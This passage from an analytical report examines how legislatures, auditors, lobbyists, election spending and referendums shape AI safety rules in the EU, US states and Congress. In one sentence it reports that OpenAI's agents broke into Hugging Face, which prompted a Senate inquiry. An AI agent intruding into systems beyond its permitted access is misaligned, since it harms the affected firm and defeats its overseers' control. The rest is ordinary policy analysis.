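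5. If either objects, the act fails and the old threshold stays. If neither does, the new threshold takes effect.

The majority in step 4 is a majority of all 720 members of the Parliament, so an objection needs 361 votes however many members take part. Suppose 560 vote, with 350 for the objection and 210 against. The objection fails, although 62.5% of those voting supported it, because absence has the same effect as a vote against. On a subject as obscure as a computation threshold, getting enough members to attend could be harder than persuading them.

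Neither institution can amend the act. If the Commission raised the threshold tenfold and most members wanted only to double it, they would have to accept the tenfold increase or veto it and leave the threshold unchanged. They could tell the Commission beforehand what they would accept. The veto probably has most of its effect this way, but without a vote that the public can see.

The Parliament or the Council can also revoke the delegation, which runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them objects. Revoking it would stop the Commission from raising the threshold, or from lowering it as training becomes more efficient. Legislators would then have to amend the Act itself to change the threshold, and in the EU only the Commission can propose such an amendment. Revocation would therefore not help members who thought the threshold was too high.

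The Parliament can veto general rules but has no vote on decisions about particular models. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to agree. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk if it has comparable capabilities. A lenient Commission could accept developers' arguments one at a time and never send the Parliament anything to block. The Commission has to publish a list of the models it classifies as posing a systemic risk, so an outsider might notice that one was missing but wouldn't learn why from the list.

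### What the Parliament gets from the AI Office

The threshold hasn't changed since legislators set it, so the Parliament hasn't had to test this veto. The Parliament's routine monitoring has also had little time to work. Members can put written questions to the Commission and invite its officials to committee meetings, and two committees share a working group that monitors how the Commission carries out the Act. The Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires the Commission to evaluate the AI Office by August 2028, including whether it has enough powers and resources, and to report to the Parliament and the Council.

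These arrangements let members ask about policy, but members can learn much less about particular cases because officials must protect developers' trade secrets and other confidential information. For example, a member might get a useful answer about how many models the Office has evaluated, but may not get one about what it found in a named developer's model.

It is hard to name a decision about a frontier model that the Office changed because the Parliament objected. But this is poor evidence that the monitoring has failed, because the Office's powers to demand documents and impose fines date only from August 2026, and officials may have adjusted plans after hearing members' concerns in private. The Parliament could make its influence easier to judge by publishing what it asked the Office to do and what the Office did in response. A few years of these records would be more informative than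 the single evaluation due in 2028.

### Congress, CAISI and the White House accord

The weak legal position of the American center, CAISI, limits both the center and Congress. Congress never passed a law setting out CAISI's duties, so no such law requires the center to send legislators its agreements with developers or its assessments of their models. Congress doesn't vote on the agreements either.

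The members of Congress who asked why CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments had little power to get an answer. An ordinary member can write a letter, but only a committee can compel an official to hand over documents, and in practice its chair or majority decides whether to do so. The president's party had the majority on every committee in 2026. From January 2027 Democrats will be able to subpoena the same information. The administration could still resist, and the models concerned might no longer be important by the time the courts settled the dispute.

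Congress has looked harder at the developers than at the agencies. In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models, Axios reported. That inquiry can embarrass a company, but a senator from the president's party has more to lose by pursuing CAISI's suppressed assessments. An official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters that the agency was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Since *Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the commissioners at will, so the investigation gives Congress no independent view of what the executive is doing.

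The White House made its most prominent AI safety agreement of the year without Congress. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers companies' internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump promised to appoint someone to oversee the accord.

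The accord is voluntary, so a company that dismissed its auditor would break a promise to the president but not a law. No congressional committee has a right to see an audit, and a later president could lose interest. The FTC has sometimes treated a company's broken public promises as deception, which might give the accord a little legal weight, but officials whom the president can remove would still decide whether to pursue a case.

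Supporters of the accord can fairly reply that the six companies agreed to it within weeks of the summer's incidents, while Congress might have spent years on a law. Legislators could build on the accord by writing its terms into a statute and requiring auditors to report to a committee. Until they do, Congress cannot inspect or enforce the checks it adds.

### Who checks the auditors

State legislators have considered giving outside auditors a firmer legal role. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI systems. A developer with a certificate would get some protection from lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Another California bill, AB 1405, would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and let people report misconduct. Illinois's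 SB 315 also relies on outside auditors to check developers.

Auditors can pay better than a state government and hire people who understand frontier models, and using them means legislators don't have to decide how to run a hacking test. But it also adds another step to the chain of delegation. The auditor knows things about the model that the state doesn't, and the developer usually pays the auditor.

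If each auditor wrongly approves 20% of unsafe models, a developer that can use only one auditor has a 20% chance of getting an unsafe model approved. If the developer can quietly try three auditors who make mistakes independently, that chance rises to 49% (1 − 0.8³). This can happen without anyone being dishonest, because the developer only has to keep looking until an auditor approves the model. Auditors who depend on repeat business have a further reason to be lenient, particularly if a certificate protects the developer in court.

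A state could prevent much of this by assigning auditors itself, or by making developers disclose every audit they begin, including the ones they abandon. It could also pay another team to repeat a random sample of audits. Enrolment, as in AB 1405, is weaker. The state learns who the auditors are and people have somewhere to complain, but few people outside the auditor and the developer would know that an audit had been careless. SB 813 puts the attorney general in charge of the certifiers, and an attorney general can investigate without waiting for a complaint. The office would still need technical staff to recognise a bad certificate, and outside auditors were meant to get around the shortage of such staff.

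After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 and brought down its auditor, Arthur Andersen, the US Congress set up a board to inspect the firms that audit public companies. AI auditing has no equivalent. Careless AI audits are also harder to detect, because a bankruptcy eventually exposes false accounts, while a careless safety audit may never be discovered if nobody misuses the model.

From 2027, California's legislature will receive an annual summary of critical safety incidents reported by large frontier AI developers. SB 53, a state law in force since January 2026, requires these developers to report such incidents to the state's emergency services office, which must anonymize the details before sending legislators the summary. Legislators will be able to see whether incidents are becoming more common, but not which company was responsible or which auditor had approved its models.

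### Whether anyone can read the answers

More disclosure is useful only if someone in the legislature has the time and knowledge to use it. The British committee that investigated AI safety has 11 members, who also oversee the government's policy on business, innovation, science and trade. Its Australian counterpart had 12 members, and its hearings covered copyright and the arts as well as rogue AI agents. Its final report ranges from model testing to the power supply of data centers. These committees have staff and can call on outside experts, but AI safety is one of many subjects they cover, and few of the people working on it for them could assess an evaluation themselves.

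Developers work on a much larger scale. Information Age reported that in the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI announced it was spending more than $500,000 a day on a review of its agents' past behaviour, covering about 50 petabytes of data. At that rate, 40 days of review would cost at least $20 million, the amount the House science committee's bill would give CAISI for a year. Legislators can't repeat such a review, so they have to rely on what the company says it found or on an evaluator with enough access to check.

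Congress has had less technical help of its own since 1995, when it stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment. It now relies mainly on its research service and on the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies and has a science and technology team. Mulligan and Bamberger (2025) argue in *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance* that policymakers' limited technical expertise is one reason private companies end up making public choices. They recommend hiring experts into existing agencies, and point to the Biden administration's efforts to do so. Mulligan worked on AI policy in that White House, so she isn't a neutral judge of it. Their remedy would also strengthen the executive, because a legislature that hires no specialists of its own will find agencies harder to question once they have hired many.

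Former employees have partly filled the gap, as they did at the British hearing. They know which questions to ask, and their help costs Parliament nothing. But there are few of them, their knowledge goes out of date, and the MPs heard that contracts and financial penalties discourage others from speaking. Some will also have left on bad terms, so a committee that depends on them will learn more about the companies whose staff quit in anger than about the others.

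Permanent technical staff would help more. Embedded evaluators would too, if they reported to the legislature as well as to ministers. The Australian committee wants these evaluators to have nearly the same access to developers' systems as employees have. Prins Ralson, who heads the Australian Computer Society, asked where the government would find people capable of independent testing and how anyone would know they were capable. Legislatures face the same shortage. They would have to outbid both the regulators and the developers, or train people and expect to lose some.

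Some oversight needs very little expertise. A parliament could require a quarterly list of the models its institute asked to test, the date of each request, and whether the developer agreed. Any member could understand this list. Legislators have so far been best at exposing failures that are this easy to understand, such as a developer's refusal to let a model be tested, a late email or an unpublished assessment. They would find it much harder to notice that an institute had tested every model on time with a test that didn't work.

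## Who shaped AI safety rules when few people were watching

By the time a legislature questions officials about a rule, companies and campaigners have usually commented on the drafts. Comparing the drafts shows what changed, and letters, votes and public statements sometimes show who wanted the change. AI safety advocates deserve the same scrutiny as companies. A foundation that pays a congressional aide's salary may want to protect the public, but voters didn't choose its priorities either.

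### What policy experts noticed

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 about industry influence on American AI policy. They spoke to congressional staff, academics, grantmakers and think-tank researchers, but nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed each expert a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most.

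| Channel | Interviews that named it | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose the US a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
| Influence over academics | 10 | Funding research centres that can't afford their own computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding the contents of training data |
| Status | 7 | Politicians' wish to be close to a famous executive |
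| Influence over the media | 7 | Sponsored articles and joint events |

Donations and gifts came up in only four interviews. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details because they know more about them than their opponents do. This is similar to the deference to business expertise that Culpepper found in takeover law.

Most of the experts feared industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, the danger Stigler's theory emphasises. Most also did not think industry had already captured American AI policy.

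The numbers are counts of the interviews that named each channel, so they don't measure how much it changed any policy. The experts were not a random sample, and the list may have reminded them of channels they wouldn't otherwise have mentioned. They also spoke before California or New York passed a frontier AI law. Wei and colleagues chose to study only harmful influence by companies, although safety advocates also hold private meetings, fund academics and try to set the agenda.

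### The European code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI turns the AI Act's broad duties into specific steps. Signing is voluntary, but developers that follow the code can more easily show they comply with the Act. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), legislators added general-purpose AI to the Act late and left the duties for it rather vague, and the usual standard-setting process didn't suit the short timetable. The code's drafters therefore had a lot to decide.

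The EU's AI Office appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final text came out in July 2025. Developers also had their own workshops with the drafters, which campaign groups criticised as privileged access.

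The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers had to assess. The March draft required them to assess only four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It moved discrimination to a list of risks that developers could choose to consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act protested. The final text still requires developers to assess the four risks, but also requires them to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights.

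Companies wanted fewer duties, and many safety advocates wanted the code to focus on catastrophes. The shorter list suited both, so the drafts alone can't show whose argument succeeded. The protest may have helped restore some attention to fundamental rights, though it came from a few well-informed legislators, not the wider public.

The final code generally requires outside evaluators to test models that pose a systemic risk. A developer can skip outside testing if it has already assessed a model that is about as safe, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and can't find any. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers less reason to help train more.

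*Regulating AI Agents* concludes that industry significantly shaped the code and that the code leaves developers considerable discretion. It cites an article, published just before the final text, in which Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati accused American firms of weakening the code. Meta refused to sign, which suggests that companies didn't get everything they asked for. Expertise and access probably mattered more than money, because the drafters needed to know what developers could do.

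Most Europeans would probably have wanted a code like this, judging by Germans' strong preference for safety over innovation in the seven-country experiment. But few would have had an opinion on when a developer may skip an outside evaluation.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In California, safety advocates were the first to weigh in. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 with the formal backing of several groups, including the campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit known for warning about human extinction. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to test them, be able to shut them down, and hold back any that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage.

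Anthropic asked for changes to the bill in a public letter that July. In August, amendments removed a planned state agency for frontier models and the criminal penalty for lying to the state about safety. They also stopped the attorney general from seeking fines for careless practices that hadn't yet caused harm or an imminent threat. Wiener said the amendments were a response to Anthropic and others in the industry. Anthropic then decided the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

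OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz still opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House. Some opponents claimed that it could send developers to prison for failing to foresee how people would misuse a model. This was wrong even before the amendments, because the criminal penalty covered only false statements.

Both chambers passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of what people used them for. This is a serious argument, and some researchers with no stake in the bill agreed with it. Companies had also made this argument, so we can't tell from Newsom's explanation whether he was responding to the argument itself or to the lobbying.

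People on both sides had financial interests. Newsom asked a group of academics to recommend a better approach. One of its leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047, and Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a company that sold AI safety tools. He gave up his stake after critics pointed out that the company might profit from the bill.

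The academics recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener built a new bill, SB 53, around those ideas. In July 2025 he added requirements to publish safety plans and, from 2030, to undergo outside audits. The bill lost the audit requirement in September, days before the final votes. Anthropic endorsed the bill that month and Newsom signed it.

Much of SB 53 required what the leading developers already said they did, such as publishing a safety framework. The former staffer in Wei and colleagues' study suggested that large companies might support such laws because writing their existing practices into law would require little change from them and force competitors to match those practices. A company could have this motive and also sincerely care about safety, and an outsider would have trouble telling the two apart.

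SB 1047 failed despite receiving far more press coverage than SB 53, which passed. This would count against Culpepper's argument if press coverage were the same as public attention, but much of the coverage reached people who already worked in technology or followed it closely, and most Californians probably knew little about either bill. Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 each produced polls in their favour, using very different descriptions of what it would do. Most American voters tell pollsters that they want compulsory testing before release, so they would probably have preferred something stricter than SB 53, but also preferred SB 53 to nothing.

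### New York's late amendments

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act by large majorities in June 2025, but later amendments made it much milder. New York governors can agree to sign a bill if legislators promise to amend it in their next session. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on those terms in December, and legislators passed the amendments early the next year. According to press reports, she had first proposed replacing most of the text with that of California's law. The bill's sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, negotiated to restore some of the original text.

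The table compares the two states' bills, all of which apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

| Version | Developers with the main duties | Could it forbid the release of a dangerous model? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as vetoed | Those spending over $100 million to train a model | Yes | 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% |
| SB 53, as signed | Those with annual revenue above $500 million | No | $1 million |
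| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Those spending over $100 million on training computation | Yes | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Those with annual revenue above $500 million | No | $1 million, then $3 million |

Not every amendment favoured the companies. Developers must still report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and the amended law creates a state office to oversee developers. Hochul mainly argued that two large states with similar rules could set a national standard. Similar rules also suited technology companies, which had lobbied for a lighter law.

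Secrecy mattered more in New York than in California. Legislators had debated and approved a ban on releasing dangerous models, and a few people then removed it in private talks. The public record shows what they changed, but not what each side asked for or gave up. New Yorkers might well have accepted uniform rules as a reason for the change, but hardly any of them knew it was happening.

The changes also had effects outside New York. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026), legislators in Illinois had borrowed parts of both states' laws for their own bill by June 2026. The newspaper also found that legislators in several states had returned with narrower bills after governors vetoed or obstructed broader ones. Companies and advocates who influence the first law to pass may therefore influence several others without repeating the work.

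### A clause in the budget bill

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill of about 1,000 pages by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, later said that she hadn't known about the clause and would have voted no if she had. Her no vote would have defeated the bill, though party leaders might have found another vote or removed the clause. Being part of such a large bill clearly helped the clause pass the House.

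State attorneys general, child-safety groups, musicians and AI safety advocates campaigned against the clause while the Senate considered the bill. Two Republican senators negotiated a five-year version with exemptions, but their deal collapsed. On 1 July the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Fewer senators had opposed the clause than the margin suggests, because Ted Cruz, its leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once he had lost.

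This is the clearest case in which attention changed the result. It also fits Leicht's view that a loose coalition can stop a proposal without agreeing on a replacement. The public would probably have wanted the same outcome. According to the AI Policy Institute's figures, most voters prefer mandatory standards to no regulation, and the clause would have suspended state rules without creating federal ones. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a centre-right think tank, told Roll Call that the main objection was "you can't preempt something with nothing", where preempting a state law means overriding it with a federal one.

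### Pre-emption by other means

Republicans soon tried again, promoting new wording in November, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). They failed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026).

The president then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, ordering the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and threatening to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that politicians from both parties objected, and that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, argued that an executive order can't block states. Public opposition had less effect this time because the president didn't need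 a majority in either chamber.

The order was also much weaker than a statute, because only Congress can override state law in this way. By May 2026 the task force existed, but the Commerce Department's review of state laws had stalled, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In July the FTC argued in a proposed policy statement that federal law already overrides some state AI rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's reply that the FTC has no authority to do this.

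Pressure from Washington may have led Colorado to weaken its AI law before any court ruled on it. The state passed a broad law in 2024, which the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both challenged in court. In May 2026, Colorado replaced it with a lighter law based on notifying the people affected. Frankel (2026), in *AI Reporter*, attributes the change to industry pressure and legal challenges. The original law was mainly about discrimination, so it is a better example of how states respond to pressure than of how they regulate catastrophic risks.

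Utah's bill was much closer to AI safety policy. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, wanted large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and a House committee approved his bill without dissent. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House wrote to the Republican majority leader of the state senate in February 2026 that the bill was "unfixable", and the bill went no further. The president's influence over his own party seems a likelier explanation than money or technical expertise. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Opposing the White House on AI evidently didn't end his political career, though the result doesn't prove that voters cared about his bill.

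Industry groups kept asking Congress for a single national rule that would override state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, estimated that such a rule would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Almost 94% of that was extra tax revenue that its economist expected from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate relies on the association's own assumptions. A legislator without her own economist would find it hard to work out the right number.

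The industry does have a good argument for a national rule that doesn't depend on this estimate. A company that operates in 50 states may face 50 definitions of an AI product, and small companies are less able to afford the lawyers. Whether a national rule would be better for the public depends largely on how strict it is.

In June 2026 a House discussion draft proposed a three-year freeze on state AI laws. In a letter, 203 legislators in 42 states opposed it. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July two of the House members who wrote the draft introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from creating new duties for developers in only three areas: transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53 and the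 RAISE Act mainly concern transparency and incident reporting, so the bill was not narrow on AI safety. By mid-September no AI bill had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

After the midterms, Democrat Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, proposed a "floor" that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. If the federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York could keep its 72-hour limit, but the federal deadline would override another state's 30-day limit. It is less clear how a floor would treat a state with a shorter deadline but smaller fines. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by the start of December.

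The two sides still disagreed at a panel discussion that week. CCIA's president asked for one harmonised national approach, while Fiefia said he would bring back his bill in Utah (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). In 18 months, supporters of pre-emption had gone from seeking a ten-year freeze on most state AI laws to backing a bill that might leave the strictest ones in place. Public attention contributed to this change, as did the Democrats' victory, which had many causes besides AI.

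### Who pays for the staff

Donors can also affect policy by funding people to advise legislators. In October 2023 Politico reported that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays for fellows with technical knowledge to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, had also invested in Anthropic. Critics worried that the fellows would focus Congress on speculative catastrophes and encourage licensing rules that might protect the leading developers from competition.

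Horizon and Open Philanthropy replied that the programme exists to ease a shortage of technical staff and doesn't tell fellows which policies to support. The offices that host them supervise their work. This is a good answer to the charge that a donor was giving orders to congressional aides, but a donor can also have influence through whom the programme selects. Suppose two equally able people apply for a fellowship, one mainly worried about engineered pandemics and the other about biased hiring software. If the programme usually chose applicants like the first, Congress would hear more about pandemics, even if every fellow gave her honest opinion.

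Companies can use the same method. Two months after its first report, Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other companies were helping to fund AI fellows in Congress. Wei and colleagues cite that report, and the former staffer they interviewed thought that extra technical expertise sometimes made offices less likely to support the most extreme regulation. That may have benefited the public if the extreme proposals were badly designed, but it also gives companies that expect this effect a reason to fund fellows.

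The study's funding raises a similar question. The lead author held a fellowship at the research organisation RAND, which paid for the work from donations. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023. Nothing suggests that a donor influenced the findings, but a study of foundations' influence on AI policy, with the same questions and anonymity, would be a useful companion.

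Neither Politico report showed that a fellow had changed a particular bill. Researchers could test for this by comparing the hearings and amendments of offices that got a fellow with those of similar offices that applied but didn't get one. Voters who want more technical knowledge in Congress may not want private donors to choose who supplies it. Congress could avoid this problem by paying for the staff itself.

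### The election committees of 2026

Two networks of political committees spent far larger sums on the midterms. Leading the Future wanted light federal regulation in place of state rules, while Public First wanted stricter oversight. The table's fundraising totals come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, and its spending figures and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

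| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave half |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

People connected with frontier developers therefore paid for much of both campaigns. Neither network was fully open about its donors. Leading the Future has a nonprofit arm that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) says the campaign for tougher rules has a transparency problem too.

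Leading the Future's better record shows very little about its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. A committee that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning can expect 38 victories even if its money has no effect. Its riskier choices did badly. Republicans it backed lost close races in Montana and North Carolina, and Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina lost despite more than $4 million from the network and its allies. But Republicans did poorly overall in that election, so these defeats don't show that the money hurt the candidates either.

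The best-known contest was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the spending against him didn't necessarily decide the race, since voters had many other things to consider in choosing a member of Congress.

Few of those voters would have learned about AI policy from the attacks on Bores, which criticised his earlier work at Palantir, a software company whose tools the immigration authorities used. Parallax, a blog written by one of Anthropic's AI models, relays press reports from the early primaries that neither network's advertisements mentioned AI. The blog is a weak source with a connection to a donor, but it quotes Public First's co-founder, Brad Carson, who explained that AI wasn't the first thing on every voter's mind. Later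 in the year, other campaigns did discuss one part of the subject, data centers. Advertisers spent $173 million on messages about them during the general election, nearly all of them negative, according to the International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*.

Advertisements about immigration can still affect AI policy. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores might avoid writing a similar bill, whatever voters thought they were deciding. A critic quoted in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* believes this was the advertisements' purpose. Such deterrence would be hard to prove, because a bill that nobody introduces leaves no drafts to compare.

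Both networks largely withdrew from direct support in contested general elections. An analysis by The Intercept, published days before the election and reported by HR NEWS, found that they had spent $50.7 million in the primaries and just 5% of their direct spending on contested general-election races. The Intercept thought that public hostility to data centers and AI had made them cautious. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, Leading the Future instead said that primaries were a better place to make candidates known and influence their views on AI. Both explanations could be true, since primaries have fewer voters and get less coverage.

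Leading the Future lost some money because of the attention. Brockman cancelled a second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he wouldn't give again. Some candidates it had helped also disappointed it. Byron Donalds, who received more than $2 million of support and became governor-elect of Florida, came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors opposed.

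Public First's winners included Scott Wiener, who will enter the House in January. Its aims are probably nearer to what most voters say they want, though voters who never heard about them can't have endorsed them. They are also harder to achieve because, as NDTV Profit points out, blocking a federal law is easier than passing one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have at least 56 seats. Even if every Democrat agreed, supporters of a strict AI law would need as many as four Republican votes, and would then have to persuade a president who has promised never to "stifle" AI.

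## How popular votes and citizens' assemblies have handled technical questions

A ballot measure can get around a legislature that won't act and a governor or president who would veto its bills. The United States has no national referendums, but about half the states and many cities let citizens propose laws. Voters have hardly ever used this process to decide anything about AI models, but they have decided many questions about nuclear power and genetic engineering, where the details are also technical and the worst outcomes rare and severe.

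### Reactors and modified crops

| Vote | Question | Result | What government then did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, 1978 | Should the finished nuclear plant at Zwentendorf start operating? | 50.5% no | Parliament banned nuclear power, and the plant never opened |
| Sweden, 1980 | Which of three phase-out plans? | 18.9%, 39.1% and 38.7% | Finished 12 reactors, set a closing date of 2010, then dropped it |
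| Italy, 1987 | Repeal three provisions that supported nuclear power? | 72% to 81% yes | Closed every plant by 1990 |
| Italy, 2011 | Repeal the law allowing new plants? | 94% yes | Abandoned its plans |
| Switzerland, 1990 | Stop licensing new plants for ten years? | 54.5% yes | Observed the halt |
| Switzerland, 1990 | Phase out existing plants? | 52.9% no | Kept them running |
| Switzerland, 2003 | Close existing plants? Extend the halt? | 66% no, 58% no | Let the halt lapse |
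| Switzerland, 2016 | Close each reactor after 45 years? | 54.2% no | Set no fixed limit |
| Switzerland, 2017 | Accept an energy law that bans new plants? | 58.2% yes | Brought the law into force in 2018 |
| Switzerland, 1998 | Ban genetically modified animals, the release of modified organisms, and related patents? | 66.7% no | Passed a stricter gene technology law in 2003 |
| Switzerland, 2005 | Ban modified crops and livestock for five years? | 55.7% yes | Extended the ban several times |

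Austria's vote came closest to settling its question, because the plant was already built and would either run or not. The margin was about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million, and some people may have been voting on something other than the plant. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky supported it and had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents another reason to vote no. His government still obeyed the result. Austria later built a coal-fired power station nearby as a replacement, without holding a vote on it.

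Sweden's politicians had much more room for interpretation, because they offered voters three ways to phase out nuclear power and no way to keep it. Two of the plans would have finished and used 12 reactors, twice as many as were running, then closed them at a pace the economy could bear. The third would have closed the six running reactors within ten years. The result could mean that 58% wanted to finish the reactors, or that about 97% wanted to close them eventually. Parliament chose to finish the reactors and close them by 2010, a date that wasn't on the ballot. It dropped that deadline in 1997 and allowed replacement reactors in 2010, and six reactors still run.

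In 1987, 18 months after the Chernobyl accident, Italians voted on whether to repeal three legal provisions on nuclear power. One let ministers choose a plant site when local authorities failed to, one paid towns for hosting plants, and one let the state electricity company join nuclear projects abroad. Italians could not vote directly on closing their plants, because referendums of this kind can only repeal existing laws, but politicians took the vote as a verdict on nuclear power itself.

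A later Italian government passed a law allowing new nuclear plants. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government tried to avoid a referendum by withdrawing the plan, but a court let the vote go ahead that June. Turnout was about 55%, and 94% of voters chose repeal, so only about half the electorate voted for it. In 2025 another government approved a bill to bring nuclear power back.

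Swiss voters have distinguished between banning new nuclear plants and closing old ones. On one day in 1990, 54.5% approved a halt to new plants but only 47.1% approved closing the old ones, so roughly 7% or more must have wanted the halt but not the closures. In 2016, voters rejected a 45-year limit on the life of reactors, which would have closed three of the country's five the next year. Six months later they accepted a law that bans new plants and lets old ones run as long as they are safe. These votes suggest a fairly consistent wish to leave nuclear power gradually. They also left the technical judgment to specialists, because the nuclear inspectorate decides whether an old reactor is safe.

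The votes on gene technology followed a similar pattern. The 1998 proposal would have restricted laboratories as well as farms, and scientists marched against it. The 2005 proposal covered only farming and imposed a five-year ban. During the ban, the government funded about 30 research projects. Their results, reported in 2012, showed no environmental harm specific to modified crops. Parliament still extended the ban. Some farmers and shoppers wanted food free of modified crops for reasons other than safety, so better evidence about safety didn't end the dispute. A temporary halt on frontier AI training, which some campaigners want, could outlast its original justification in the same way.

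### Fluoride in the water

Since the 1950s, American towns have voted on whether to add fluoride to drinking water to prevent tooth decay. Achen and Bartels's *Democracy for Realists* uses these votes as an example of direct democracy going wrong. Dentists and public health officials supported fluoridation, while opponents called it poison, forced medication or a communist plot. Voters rejected it in roughly three-fifths of the local referendums of the 1950s and 1960s, and most of those towns did not fluoridate their water. Councils that made the decision themselves were more likely than voters to adopt it.

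A no vote on fluoridation could be reasonable for someone who couldn't judge the chemistry. Suppose a voter expected fluoride to save her family $500 in dental bills, but thought there was a 1% chance that it would do harm she would pay $100,000 to avoid. The expected harm is $1,000, so she would vote no even though she thought the opponents were almost certainly wrong. On an AI ballot, the same reasoning would favour strict rules. Whether that would be a mistake depends on how reasonable the voter's estimate of the risk is, and a frightening campaign can easily raise that estimate.

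The experts' case for fluoridation has also weakened slightly. In 2024 the US National Toxicology Program concluded, with moderate confidence, that fluoride at more than twice the level recommended for American water is associated with lower IQ in children. It didn't have enough data to judge the recommended level. The finding is a reason not to treat every vote against expert advice as an error, though it doesn't support the claim that fluoridation was a communist plot. Leaving the decision to representatives doesn't guarantee that expert advice will prevail, since legislators in Utah and Florida ended fluoridation in 2025.

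Voters can sometimes correct a mistake when they see its results. The city council of Calgary, Canada, stopped fluoridating its water in 2011. Researchers later found more tooth decay among children there than in Edmonton, which still fluoridated its water, and in 2021 62% of Calgary's voters supported bringing fluoridation back. Voters can rarely make a comparison like this for AI safety policy.

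### Whether initiatives raise congruence

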